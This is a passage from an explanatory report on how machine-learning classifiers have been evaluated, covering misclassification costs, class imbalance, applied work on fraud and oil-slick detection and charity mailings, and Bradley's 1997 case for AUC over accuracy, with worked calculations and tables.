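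These experiments used the same penalty for both kinds of error. Turney expected ICET's lead to grow when the penalties differed, because the other algorithms could not take the difference into account, but the results were mixed. ICET scored 25% to EG2's 39% when a false alarm cost eight times as much as a missed illness, but 39% to EG2's 40% when the ratio was reversed. He suspected that missed illnesses were harder to reduce because sick patients were usually the rarer class, which gave the algorithm fewer examples to learn from. The comparison was also imperfect, since he had let the total penalty rise with the ratio, and higher penalties tended to shrink the gaps between algorithms anyway.

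### Separating probabilities from costs

Pruning that ignores costs can remove useful questions from a decision tree. *Pruning Decision Trees with Misclassification Costs* (Bradford, Kunz and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a branch with 100 patients, five of them sick. One more question would separate out the five sick patients and five healthy ones. The tree makes five errors with or without the question, so a program that counts errors removes it. But if missing a sick patient costs ten times as much as a false alarm, removing the question raises the cost from 5 to 50, because five missed patients replace five false alarms.

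They tested pruning methods on ten two-class data sets from the UCI repository, training on a quarter of the data and testing on the rest, and repeated this ten times. An error on the rarer class cost either 10 or 100 times as much as the opposite error. Unpruned trees did about as well as the best pruned ones, provided the researchers adjusted the probabilities at the leaves. The main benefit of pruning was smaller trees. At a cost ratio of 10, unpruned trees averaged 670 nodes, compared with 47 for the method that pruned most.

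The adjustment, called the Laplace correction, adds one imaginary case of each class to every leaf. If a leaf has three healthy patients and no sick ones, the raw estimate of the probability of sickness is zero, but three cases are too few to support that estimate. The corrected estimate is (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%. At a cost ratio of 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the tree should label the leaf "sick". With 20 healthy patients and no sick ones, the corrected estimate is 1/22, or about 5%, so the label should be "healthy".

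No pruning method was best on every data set, and on some data sets the best method changed with the costs. Bradford and colleagues concluded that it would usually be enough to build one tree that estimates probabilities and reuse it with different costs. Elkan later similarly recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs when making each decision, after smoothing the probabilities or adjusting the threshold if necessary.

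Pedro Domingos's MetaCost, published in 1999, accounts for costs without changing the underlying algorithm. According to the University of Waikato's *Metacost* documentation, it starts with bagging, which trains many classifiers on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions. MetaCost uses the combined predictions to estimate class probabilities for each training case. It then gives each case the label with the lowest expected cost, even if that label is false, and trains one final classifier on the new labels. With the German credit costs, a customer who repaid but had an estimated 20% probability of defaulting would be labeled a defaulter in the training data.

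Because MetaCost changes the labels of individual cases, it can handle any number of classes and any table of costs, which Ting's single weight per class could not. The final classifier is also faster to use than the whole collection of models, and easier to interpret if the underlying algorithm produces readable models. In tests on a large set of benchmark data, Domingos found that MetaCost almost always produced substantially lower costs than either using the same algorithm without cost information or changing the class proportions.

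### An inconsistent table of costs

Elkan argues that even the well-known German credit costs contain a mistake. A bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid it. The two entries in the "refuses" row should therefore be equal, but they are 0 and 1. The 1 is profit the bank failed to earn, while the 5 is money it lost, so the table measures costs from two different starting points.

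He illustrates this with a bank that has four customers, one of each type. The bank earns 1 on the loan that is repaid and loses 5 on the one that is not, for a net loss of 4. If all four customers had received loans and repaid them, it would have gained 4. The difference is 8, but the total costs in the table are 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

The mistake does not change which applicants the bank should refuse. A consistent table would have 0 for both kinds of refusal, 5 for a loan that is not repaid and −1 for one that is. Lending is then worthwhile when 5p is less than 1 − p, which again gives a threshold of 1/6. For any fixed group of applicants, classifiers also rank in the same order under both tables, because the two total costs always differ by the number of good customers. The rankings can differ when the comparison is between groups with different numbers of good customers, as in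 Elkan's example.

A similar mistake is to count the same profit twice, by charging the bank 1 for refusing a good customer and also crediting it with 1 for accepting one. The threshold would rise from 1/6 to 2/7, and the bank would lend to people it should refuse. Elkan recommended recording benefits instead of costs, all measured from the bank's position before the decision.

### Who knows the costs?

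Some users could supply costs. The telephone company NYNEX helped fund Pazzani's research. *Parameter Tuning for Nynex Max*, a slide from a separate talk, lists costs for mistaken diagnoses of telephone faults, including 122 for one confusion and 200 for another. Such precise figures were unusual. Turney found little information on the costs of errors in medicine, though he thought unequal costs were more realistic for most medical applications.

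A single cost figure may not be enough. Turney pointed out in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* that the cost of an error can depend on the individual patient, on how much time an alarm leaves to respond, or on whether the classifier has already caught the same problem. In card fraud, the cost depends on the size of the transaction.

Researchers who had no real cost figures had to make them up. Ting drew most of his at random from the whole numbers 1 to 10, and Bradford's group used ratios of 10 and 100. Results for one set of costs may not apply to another. The bank's classifier from the start of the report misses 20 frauds and raises 300 false alarms. Suppose a rival misses 10 and raises 400. If a missed fraud costs $500 and a false alarm $10, the rival is cheaper, at $9,000 against $13,000. If a missed fraud costs only $50 and a false alarm still costs $10, the original is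 cheaper, at $4,000 against $4,500. The two classifiers cost the same when a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Provost and Fawcett's method would represent that ratio as the slope of a line on an ROC plot.

According to Drummond and Holte (2005), researchers in cost-sensitive learning came to prefer reporting expected cost for a range of cost tables. This shows how the results depend on costs, but it gives the reader many results to weigh instead of one.

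Supporters of cost-sensitive learning could reply that a rough estimate of the cost ratio is often better than none, since maximising accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, a ratio of 1. Suppose missing a fraud is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but the bank guesses five. If its probabilities are reliable, the bank should flag transactions with more than a 9% chance of fraud, but it flags only those above 17% and so mishandles the ones in between. A bank that maximised accuracy would use a threshold of 50% and mishandle everything between 9% and 50%. A guess between 1 and the true ratio can therefore only help, but an overestimate can do harm. If the true ratio is 2 and the bank guesses 20, it will flag everything above 5% instead of 33%, which could easily be worse than using 50%.

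Turney tested how much a wrong estimate of the error penalty mattered by training ICET with a penalty of $100 per error and then testing it with different penalties. At $50, its cost was 33% of his benchmark, compared with 43% for the best of the other algorithms. At $500, the figures were almost equal, at 62% and 63%. This supports the use of rough estimates, but only indirectly. Both kinds of error had the same penalty, so he tested wrong guesses about the cost of errors relative to medical tests, but not about how much worse one kind of error was than the other.

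A bank can at least get a plausible range of error costs from its fraud department. Researchers comparing general-purpose algorithms on dozens of public data sets usually had no such source, so they were attracted to a measure that didn't require costs.

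## Rare classes in applied work: fraud, oil spills and direct mail, 1995 to 2005

Unlike researchers who worked only with public data, those who built classifiers for a telephone company or an environmental agency had a user with a particular purpose. These users usually wanted to find rare cases, so they learned little from a high accuracy. Kubat, Holte and Matwin, in *Learning When Negative Examples Abound* (1997), repeat a medical example from Kononenko and Bratko, in which a specialist correctly diagnosed 64% of cases in a field where 80% belonged to one class. He could have raised his accuracy to 80% by giving every patient the most common diagnosis, but he would then have missed every case outside that class.

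### Cloned telephones

In the mid-1990s, thieves could intercept a cellular phone's identification numbers and program them into another phone, whose calls were then billed to the real customer. Fawcett and Provost (1996), in *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective User Profiling*, described a program, DC-1, that searched for this kind of fraud in four months of call records from the New York area. It learned rules from individual defrauded accounts, such as that calls made from the Bronx at night were probably fraudulent, and kept the rules that recurred across accounts. It then measured how far each customer's calls on a given day departed from that customer's habits, and raised an alarm when the combined evidence passed a threshold.

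Fawcett and Provost (1997) reported a fuller set of tests in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*. Each test set had 5,000 account-days, each covering one account on one day. The researchers set the share of fraudulent account-days at 20%. They estimated that a false alarm cost $5 of an analyst's time and that missed fraud cost 40 cents per minute of stolen airtime. They set each detector's threshold twice, once for the highest accuracy and once for the lowest cost.

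| Detector | Best accuracy | Lowest cost | Accuracy at lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm every day | 20% | $20,000 | 20% |
| Never raise an alarm | 80% | $18,111 | 80% |
| Overlapping calls or impossible journeys | 82% | $17,578 | 82% |
| Jumps in total usage | 88% | $6,938 | 85% |
| DC-1's best single monitor (evening calls) | 89% | $7,940 | 85% |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 90% | $6,557 | 88% |
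| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 | 91% |

The second row implies that a missed day of fraud cost about $18 on average, or 45 minutes of airtime. The third row describes a standard industry check for overlapping calls, or for calls too far apart for one person to have made both. Its alarms were usually right, but it missed so many frauds that it saved only 3% of what the company would have lost by doing nothing.

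The evening-calls monitor had a slightly higher best accuracy than the usage detector but cost $1,000 more. At the thresholds that minimized cost, both were 85% accurate. The usage detector probably cost less because it tended to catch the longest thefts, which count the same as short ones when accuracy is calculated. Fawcett and Provost warned that their figures might understate its cost, since its false alarms would fall on the heaviest users, and annoying the best customers could cost far more than the $5 they had assumed for a false alarm.

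This was the only pair of learned or hand-built detectors that changed places between the two measures, and their best accuracies were only one point apart, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.5 points across ten test runs. DC-1 beat the hand-built methods on both measures. A mistake in the earlier experiment mattered more than the choice of measure. In 1996, the hand-built methods had beaten DC-1, with 94% accuracy and a cost of $3,303, but the researchers later found that some of these methods had been built from data that overlapped with the test data. After they removed the overlap, the cost roughly doubled.

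Their stronger argument against a single accuracy figure was that operating conditions kept changing. The amount of fraud varied from month to month, and the cost of an error changed with the contracts between telephone companies. To simulate this, they trained one detector on data with 20% fraud and tested it on data with 1% to 25% fraud. A second detector, whose threshold they reset for each proportion, was always cheaper, and its advantage grew as the proportion moved away from 20%. They concluded that researchers needed ways to compare classifiers without knowing the exact costs or class distribution, and they were already working on a method based on ROC curves.

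### Unpaid bills and bank fraud

AT&T had a similar problem with customers who never paid. In *Fraud/Uncollectible Debt Detection Using a Bayesian Network Based Learning System* (1995), the AT&T researchers Ezawa and Schuermann treated it as predicting a rare yes-or-no outcome. They used Bayesian networks, which represent the probabilistic relations among a set of variables. They wanted a probability for each customer or call because a label alone would not be enough to decide what action to take.

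Ezawa, Singh and Norton (1996), in *Learning Goal Oriented Bayesian Networks for Telecommunications Risk Management*, found that standard methods for learning these networks could do very badly at classification. These methods model how all the variables relate to one another, and whether the customer pays is only one of those variables. Ezawa and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm to build networks specifically for predicting unpaid accounts. They objected to the goal of the learning method, whereas Fawcett and Provost were more concerned with how to evaluate the result.

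In *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*, Stolfo, Fan and colleagues worked on combining fraud models from several banks and called both accuracy and ROC curves misleading for this purpose. They preferred to measure costs directly, which a bank can do if it knows the size of every transaction. An ROC curve ignores those amounts and counts a $10 fraud and a $10,000 fraud as one positive each.

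### Oil slicks and the geometric mean

Oil appears as a dark patch in a satellite radar image of the sea, but many dark patches have other causes. Kubat, Holte and Matwin were developing a system to tell oil slicks from the other patches. One of their early data sets had 21 slicks and 350 other patches, so a program that never reported a slick would have been 94% accurate.

Kubat and colleagues scored their classifiers with the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes:

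g = √(share of positives correct × share of negatives correct)

Suppose a classifier finds 14 of the 21 slicks and correctly dismisses 280 of the 350 other patches. Its accuracy is 294/371, or 79%, which is worse than never reporting a slick. Its geometric mean is

√(0.667 × 0.80) = 73%

The program that never reports a slick has a geometric mean of √(0 × 1) = 0, whereas the ordinary average of the two shares would be 50%. For a given ordinary average, the geometric mean is also higher when the two shares are closer together. A classifier that is right on 70% of each class scores 70%, while one right on 90% of one class and 50% of the other scores 67%.

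The team chose the measure because it fitted their customer's requirements, and it needs no cost figures. It still implies a relative weight for the two kinds of error. When a classifier is equally accurate on both classes, gaining one percentage point on the slicks makes up for losing one point on the other patches. With 21 slicks and 350 other patches, missing one slick therefore counts as much as about 17 false alarms. That ratio depends on the mix of patches in the data set, and would change if the team collected more images of clean water.

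Kubat and colleagues used the geometric mean to study why rare classes are hard to learn. They generated 50 positive cases and between 50 and 800 negative ones from two overlapping normal distributions. As the number of negatives grew, C4.5's geometric mean fell from about 70% to below 40%, although its accuracy on the negatives was above 90%. Where the classes overlapped, negatives came to surround each positive case, so a decision tree either labelled the whole area negative or drew a tiny region around each positive.

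Their own program, SHRINK, labelled such mixed areas positive. For each attribute, it started with the range that contained all the positive cases and narrowed it step by step, keeping the range with the highest geometric mean. On the generated data, its geometric mean stayed slightly above 75% however many negatives there were. With all the available negatives, it beat C4.5 on three of six real data sets. It won on one of the two sets of oil slicks, by 67.5% to 48.2%, and lost on the other, by 73.8% to 80.5%.

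The most direct evidence against accuracy came when they reran SHRINK with accuracy in place of the geometric mean. Once negatives outnumbered positives by more than three to one, and sometimes at lower ratios, the program labelled everything negative. SHRINK was now using accuracy to choose a classifier, so evaluating the chosen classifier with a better measure would not have prevented the failure.

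### Leaving the choice to the user

By 1998 the team had a larger data set of 937 dark patches from nine radar images, of which 41 (4.4%) were slicks. The data set later became a standard exercise in tutorials such as Machine Learning Mastery's *imbalanced classification model to detect oil spills*. The team compared SHRINK with one-sided selection, a method that discards negative training cases that are redundant or close to the positives. The accuracies and geometric means below are calculated from the results for each class.

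| | Slicks found | Other patches dismissed | Accuracy | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never report a slick | 0% | 100% | 95.6% | 0% |
| SHRINK | 82.5% | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.9% |
| One-sided selection | 76.0% | 86.6% | 86.1% | 81.1% |

One-sided selection scores clearly higher on the geometric mean, but some users might still prefer SHRINK. On these data, SHRINK would find two or three more slicks but raise about 230 more false alarms. It is the better choice for anyone who would accept more than about 86 false alarms to avoid missing one slick. An agency responsible for a protected coastline might accept that many, but one that has to send an aircraft to check each alarm might not.

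In *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost* (2000), Chris Drummond and Holte explained why the team had turned to ROC analysis. They wrote that slicks were rare, and that the proportion of slicks in the experimental batches was unlikely to match the proportion in practice. The researchers also felt that each user should decide how many false alarms to accept for each slick found. An ROC curve leaves that choice to the user, whereas a geometric mean fixes the trade-off in advance for everyone. The curve also doesn't depend on how many slicks are in a batch.

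Drummond and Holte had reservations about ROC curves too. They found it hard to see from a plot how much better one classifier was than another, or for which costs it was better, so they proposed plotting expected cost instead.

### A decision tree with one leaf

In the 1998 data-mining contest KDD-98, entrants used a charity's records of past donors to decide whom to ask for another gift. The training data covered 95,412 people, about 5% of whom had given again. Each letter cost $0.68, and the data recorded how much each donor gave. In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (2001), Zadrozny and Elkan wrote that they knew of no other public data set with real error costs.

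With its usual pruning, C4.5 reduced its tree to a single leaf that predicted nobody would donate. This prediction was 95% accurate but raised no money. Mailing all 96,367 people in the test set would have made a profit of $10,560, even though predicting that everyone would donate would have been only about 5% accurate.

C4.5 was working correctly when it produced a single leaf. Maximising accuracy means predicting a donation only when its probability exceeds 50%, and one of Zadrozny and Elkan's better methods estimated that nobody in the test set had more than a 17% probability of donating. But the charity should write to anyone whose probability of giving, multiplied by the likely gift, exceeds $0.68. For a likely gift of $15, that means anyone with a probability above 4.5%.

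Zadrozny and Elkan compared several ways of estimating the probabilities and measured the profit from following this rule. They used the same predictions of gift size throughout.

| Source of the probabilities | Profit on the test set |
|---|---|
| C4.5 with pruning | $0 |
| Naive Bayes | $9,531 |
| C4.5 without pruning | $10,538 |
| Writing to everyone | $10,560 |
| The same 5% for everyone | $12,252 |
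| Naive Bayes, corrected | $14,642 |
| C4.5 without pruning, corrected | $14,741 |

Even with pruning turned off, the tree made slightly less money than writing to everyone, and less than assuming that all past donors were equally likely to give. Many of its leaves held too few people for reliable estimates. Zadrozny and Elkan got the best result by ignoring branches with fewer than 200 training cases and pulling the remaining estimates towards the overall average of 5%.

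The two naive Bayes results differ for another reason, the accuracy of the probabilities. The correction sorted the training cases by score, divided them into ten equal groups and replaced each score with the actual share of donors in its group. This kept the groups in order but discarded the order within each group, so it could not have improved the ranking, yet profit rose by more than half. Zadrozny and Elkan decided against reporting AUC partly because many of their ROC curves crossed and partly because AUC depends only on the ranking, so it does not show whether well-ordered scores are also accurate probabilities.

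### The 2000 workshop

By 2000, class imbalance had become a research topic of its own, and the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a workshop on it. One of the workshop papers, *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?* (Margineantu, 2000), framed imbalance mainly as a problem of costs. On this view, unequal class sizes mattered in practice because mistakes on the rare class were usually much more costly, and researchers should state the costs and minimise them with existing methods of cost-sensitive learning.

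Margineantu also pointed out that the class proportions in the training data may differ from those in the data the classifier is later used on, a problem he thought the field had neglected. The difference can come from how researchers collect the data, or from deliberately adding or removing cases to balance the classes. If the mix of cases within each class stays the same, researchers can correct for the difference by multiplying each class's estimated probability by its new share of the population, dividing by its share of the training data, and rescaling the results to add up to one.

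The correction can be large. Suppose a fraud detector trained on data with 20% fraud gives an account-day a 50% probability of fraud, but only 1% of account-days are fraudulent in practice. Multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its real frequency to its training frequency gives 0.5 × 0.01/0.20 = 0.025 for fraud and 0.5 × 0.99/0.80 = 0.619 for honest use. The corrected probability of fraud is therefore 0.025/0.644, or about 4%.

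In an experiment on one artificial problem with three randomly generated tables of costs, two methods that applied costs to corrected probabilities did better than reweighting the training cases. Margineantu took this as further proof that reweighting was a poor method, which is a strong conclusion to draw from such a small experiment.

### When the best classifier is hardly better than none

Drummond and Holte came to think that researchers were blaming the measure for a difficulty that often lay in the problem itself. In *Severe Class Imbalance* (2005), they argued that when imbalance is severe, a rule that always chooses the common class is very hard to beat, even with the best possible classifier.

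They measured success by the fraction of the trivial rule's errors or costs that a classifier removes. If the trivial rule is wrong 1% of the time, a classifier with an error rate of 0.4% removes 60% of its errors. With two equally common classes, the trivial rule is wrong half the time, so a classifier that removes 60% of its errors has an error rate of 20%.

In one of their examples, the scores of the two classes follow normal distributions, far enough apart that the best possible classifier has an error rate of 10% when the classes are equally common. The next table shows how its errors change as the number of negatives grows. Each row has 100 positives, and the classifier uses the threshold that minimises total errors.

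| Negatives per positive | Positives missed | False alarms | Errors by the best classifier | Errors by the trivial rule | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.965 |
| 10 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 100 | 0.965 |
| 50 | 60 | 12 | 72 | 100 | 0.965 |

The classifier removes 80% of the errors in the first row but only 28% in the last. No algorithm could do better on the same data, because the two classes overlap. AUC is 0.965 in every row, which is why Drummond and Holte felt that it "obscures the severe imbalance problem". A high AUC does not guarantee that any threshold is much better than ignoring the rare class.

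The result depends on the shape of the distributions. With more extreme scores than a normal distribution produces, the best classifier could be no better than the trivial rule at a ratio of only eight to one. With scores spread evenly over two partly overlapping ranges, its relative advantage did not shrink, because large groups of cases in each class lay outside the overlap. Drummond and Holte looked informally for such groups in the trees that C4.5 built on ten UCI data sets. The groups included nearly all the cases in only one data set, which was about chess endgames.

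The same argument applies to unequal costs, so a high cost for errors on the rare class can cancel out its rarity. If negatives outnumber positives 100 to one, a missed positive has to cost about 100 times as much as a false alarm to offset the imbalance.

The fraud experiments came close to this balance. Missing every fraud would have cost $18,111, and raising an alarm every day would have cost $20,000. Both trivial rules were therefore expensive, and DC-1 could cut the cost by 70%. But the researchers had set the share of fraud at 20%. At 1%, with the same prices, missing every fraud would have cost about $900, and raising an alarm every day would have cost $24,750. That ratio, 27 to one, is in the range where Drummond and Holte found little room for improvement.

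In the mailing data, the imbalances in class size and cost also nearly cancelled out. There were about 19 non-donors for every donor, and losing a typical gift of around $15 cost about 22 times as much as wasting a letter. Maximising accuracy was clearly to blame for the useless one-leaf tree here, but the problem was also hard. Writing to everyone wasted about $62,000 on people who gave nothing, and the best method improved on that result by only about $4,200, or 7%. For the charity, this still meant 40% more profit. Drummond and Holte accepted that a small gain over the trivial rule occasionally makes the difference between success and failure, and that their argument did not cover searches in which finding a few of the positives is enough.

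For severe imbalance, they advised redefining the classes before trying new algorithms. One of them had worked on predicting wheel failures on trains. Very few wheels fail, but a train car has eight wheels and a train has hundreds, so failures are much less rare if the task is to predict which car or train will have one. Operators might keep most of the benefit, because knowing the exact wheel may add little. Fawcett and Provost had made a similar change when they classified days of phone use instead of single calls, though mainly because single calls were too erratic to judge.

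## Bradley's 1997 argument for AUC as the single number to report

In a 1997 paper in *Pattern Recognition*, Bradley argued that researchers comparing learning algorithms without a particular user in mind should report AUC instead of accuracy, and he compared the two measures on the same classifiers. He had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Queensland and was comparing algorithms for medical diagnosis in general. Unlike the researchers looking for fraud and oil slicks, who had customers with particular needs, he had no particular hospital to decide how many false alarms it would accept.

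### The need for a single figure

Bradley thought the ROC curve was a good tool for choosing a classifier's threshold. But researchers comparing several classifiers often want a single number for each, and at the time they often used accuracy estimated by cross-validation. Accuracy describes a classifier at one threshold, normally the one that should produce the fewest errors. Bradley noted that users rarely know the costs of errors, so they often specify the error rates they can accept.

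Reporting the true positive rate and specificity separately may not show which of two classifiers is better. Suppose one catches 80% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, while another catches 90% and clears 80%. They could be the same classifier at two thresholds, or one could be much better than the other once both are set to catch 90%.

Bradley concluded that researchers needed a measure that did not depend on the threshold or the class distribution and was easy to extend to include costs and benefits. AUC meets the first two requirements. He did not show how to add costs to it, and he omitted this requirement from the list of AUC's advantages in his conclusion.

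### Nine classifiers and six medical data sets

Bradley tested six algorithms, two of them in several versions, which made nine classifiers for each data set:

- C4.5, the decision tree program
- the Multiscale Classifier, a decision tree program he had developed with Brian Lovell, with two methods of pruning
- a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold
- a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, with two, four or eight hidden units
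- a nearest-neighbour method that consults the five most similar training cases
- a quadratic discriminant function, which fits a normal distribution to each class

He used default settings wherever he could, because tuning would have favoured the algorithms he knew best.

Two of the data sets came from colleagues in Brisbane, one describing images of cervical cells and the other describing heart surgery patients. The remaining four were public data sets on breast cancer, diabetes, and heart disease in Cleveland and Hungary. The surgical data recorded how much blood each patient lost, so Bradley had to create two classes. He counted the quarter of patients who bled most as positive, and acknowledged that the cut-off was arbitrary and included some patients whose doctors had not considered their bleeding excessive.

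Bradley used ten-fold cross-validation with the same folds for every classifier. To draw ROC curves, he varied how readily each algorithm classified a case as positive. For the nearest-neighbour method, he changed how many of the five neighbours had to be positive. For the perceptrons, he moved the output cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the decision trees, he changed the relative costs of the two errors during pruning, so each point on the curve came from a differently pruned tree. This gave him 7 to 15 points per curve and more than 6,000 confusion matrices in total. He calculated the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

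Bradley had ten curves for every classifier, one per fold. He could pool the results at each setting, but the same setting might yield few positive predictions in one fold and many in another, and pooling such points tends to lower the area under the combined curve. He could instead calculate the ten areas and average them, although this gives no average curve. He averaged the areas for the reported AUCs and pooled the results for the plots, so the area under a plotted curve need not match the reported AUC.

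### The Wilcoxon statistic

Bradley anticipated the objection that the area was an arbitrary feature of the curve. He replied that the area is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, and that statisticians already estimated this probability with the Wilcoxon test.

The Wilcoxon calculation uses ranks instead of comparing every pair. In the seven-case example from the start of the report, the positives scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the negatives 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the lowest score has rank 1, the positives have ranks 7, 5 and 3, which add up to 15. The lowest possible total for three positives is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Subtracting 6 from 15 gives 9, the number of correctly ordered pairs. Dividing 9 by the 12 positive-negative pairs gives the AUC of 0.75.

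Bradley contrasted this with the probability that a classifier labels both members of a random pair correctly. For a threshold t, this is

P(positive scores above t) × P(negative scores below t)

The observer with a d′ of 2 from the discussion of signal detection would label both correctly 71% of the time with a threshold halfway between the means, but only 61% of the time with the cautious threshold that allows 5% false alarms. The observer would rank the pair correctly 92% of the time with either threshold. Bradley used the same symbol for the probability of labelling both correctly as for accuracy, but these are different quantities. The observer's accuracy at the halfway threshold is 84%. Bradley's argument still holds, because both quantities depend on the threshold.

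### How uncertain is an area?

The link with the Wilcoxon statistic also gave Bradley a standard error. He used the formula from Hanley and McNeil given earlier, which requires two probabilities, Q₁ and Q₂, besides the area A. Researchers can count these from the data, as in the CT example, or use a shortcut that assumes a particular family of distributions:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

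Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution made little difference to the standard error. For the CT scans, the shortcut gave 0.031, compared with 0.032 from direct counting.

In the bleeding data, a typical test fold had about three positives and eight negatives, and the average AUC was about 0.66. The shortcut gives Q₁ = 0.493 and Q₂ = 0.525, and A² is 0.436. The standard error for one fold is therefore

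SE = √{[0.66 × 0.34 + 2 × (0.493 − 0.436) + 7 × (0.525 − 0.436)] / (3 × 8)} = 0.20

For all 113 patients, about 28 of them positive, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.06. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.78, or from barely better than guessing to fairly good. In the breast cancer data, a single fold had about 24 positives and 45 negatives, and an AUC of 0.96 would have a standard error of only 0.03.

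Bradley compared the formula's standard errors with how much the AUC varied across the ten folds. The two averaged 0.0770 and 0.0771 and had a correlation of 0.96, so he concluded that researchers could use the variation between folds to estimate the standard error.

Bradley argued for AUC partly because its standard error fell as the area or the number of test cases increased. But the standard error of accuracy also falls with more test cases, and as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%. On the bleeding data, the quadratic discriminant had an accuracy of 79.1%, with a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points by the usual formula for a proportion. Its AUC of 73.3% had a standard error of about 5.9 points. Bradley found that AUC varied less than accuracy mainly when accuracy was high or there were plenty of test cases.

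### What the two measures found

Bradley tested for differences between the algorithms with analysis of variance, which compares the variation between their averages with the unexplained variation. He treated the folds as a separate source of variation because some contained harder cases than others. When he found a significant difference, he used Duncan's multiple range test to sort the nine classifiers into possibly overlapping groups within which the averages did not differ significantly.

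Bradley found significant differences at the 1% level on all six data sets when he used AUC. With accuracy, he found significant differences on five, and on two of those only at the 5% level. The test statistic was higher for AUC on every data set except breast cancer.

The next table shows the number of groups and the best classifier for each measure. The last column, calculated from Bradley's averages, compares how the two measures ranked all nine classifiers. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

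| Data set | Cases (positive) | Groups by accuracy | Groups by AUC | Highest accuracy | Highest AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cells | 117 (50%) | none | 3 | Network, 2 units: 91.7% | Network, 2 units: 98.6% | 0.81 |
| Bleeding | 113 (25%) | 2 | 2 | Quadratic: 79.1% | Quadratic: 73.3% | 0.02 |
| Breast cancer | 683 (35%) | 3 | 3 | Quadratic: 94.2% | Quadratic: 98.2% | 0.88 |
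| Diabetes | 768 (35%) | 3 | 4 | Network, 2 units: 78.4% | Network, 2 units: 85.3% | 0.73 |
| Cleveland heart | 297 (46%) | 4 | 3 | Quadratic: 86.3% | Perceptron: 91.2% | 0.61 |
| Hungarian heart | 261 (38%) | 2 | 3 | Network, 2 units: 79.3% | Perceptron: 87.8% | 0.86 |

The same classifier came first on both measures in four of the six data sets, and Bradley reported good agreement between the rankings overall. This holds for every data set except the bleeding one, where the rankings were almost unrelated. There, the Multiscale Classifier took the bottom two places for accuracy but came second and third for AUC. Many of these differences may be noise, given the large standard errors. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), a much larger study, reported that the choice of metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of data sets, from a collection of 2,047.

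Bradley's best example of a failure that accuracy can hide was C4.5 on the bleeding data. Its accuracy was 71.7%, within eight points of the best classifier's, but its AUC was 48.7%, about what guessing would produce. Bradley remarked that the tree was "actually doing very little work". Pruning had removed so much of it that it rarely predicted excessive bleeding.

Comparing the classifiers with a rule that never predicted excessive bleeding would also have revealed the problem. About 75% of the patients were negative, so that rule would have been about 75% accurate. Five of the nine classifiers did worse, and a sixth matched it. Bradley did not report this baseline. AUC makes the comparison easier because guessing always has an expected area of 50%, whereas the accuracy of always choosing the more common class ranged from 50% to 75% across his data sets.

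### A good ranking with a bad threshold

The perceptron ranked higher by AUC than by accuracy on all six data sets. On the Cleveland data, its accuracy of 75.0% put it seventh out of nine, but its AUC of 91.2% was the highest. The quadratic discriminant had the highest accuracy, 86.3%, and an AUC of 90.8%. At the default thresholds, the perceptron would have made about 34 more errors than the quadratic discriminant on the 297 patients. If doctors could have adjusted the thresholds, the two might have performed about equally well.

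The gap was even larger on the breast cancer data. The perceptron's accuracy was 72.2%, more than 18 points below the next classifier, yet it ranked 94.5% of pairs correctly. A perceptron can only separate classes with a straight boundary, and Bradley attributed the low accuracy to this limit. But the perceptron ranked cases by the same weighted sum of inputs it used to classify them, so a badly placed threshold seems a more likely explanation. If the scores in both classes followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 94.5% would correspond to about 87% accuracy with a threshold halfway between the means.

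The way a perceptron learns makes this plausible. It adjusts its weights and threshold after each mistake, so if no straight boundary separates the training cases, the adjustments never end. The final threshold may then depend on when training stops. AUC was more informative here because it showed that the perceptron ranked cases well enough that a different threshold could improve its classifications.

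### Are more significant differences better?

Bradley's main experimental argument was that AUC detected differences between algorithms better than accuracy did. AUC has an advantage on small test sets because the order of the scores can provide finer distinctions than the number of correct predictions. A fold with 11 patients, for example, allows only 12 possible accuracies, from 0 to 11 correct.

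A measure can detect more differences between classifiers and still measure the wrong thing. Running time would probably separate the nine classifiers on every data set, but a doctor could not use it to find the one that gave the best diagnoses. AUC therefore needs a separate justification, and Bradley had one, because AUC is the probability of a correct ranking. This is a good reason to use AUC if the user cares about the whole ranking. If only part of the ranking matters, differences elsewhere can change the AUC without affecting the user.

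AUC can also miss a difference that matters to the user. In *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020) describe a study in which a computer and radiologists classified breast tumours as benign or malignant. Their AUCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.21). The researchers thought that missing a cancer was worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy, so they also compared the part of the curve where the true positive rate was at least 90%. The computer did significantly better in that region (p = 0.03).

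The significance levels in Bradley's own tests are probably too optimistic as well. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their cases, so the ten results are not independent. Baygin and colleagues give a correction for comparing two algorithms on overlapping samples. For R results, it replaces the usual factor of 1/R in the variance of the average difference with

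1/R + (size of test set / size of training set)

With ten folds, this is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.21 instead of 0.10, which makes the standard error about 45% larger. Roth found that the usual 95% confidence intervals from cross-validation contained the true value only 55% of the time. These problems affect both accuracy and AUC, so AUC might still detect more differences after a correction. But some of the differences Bradley found could disappear.

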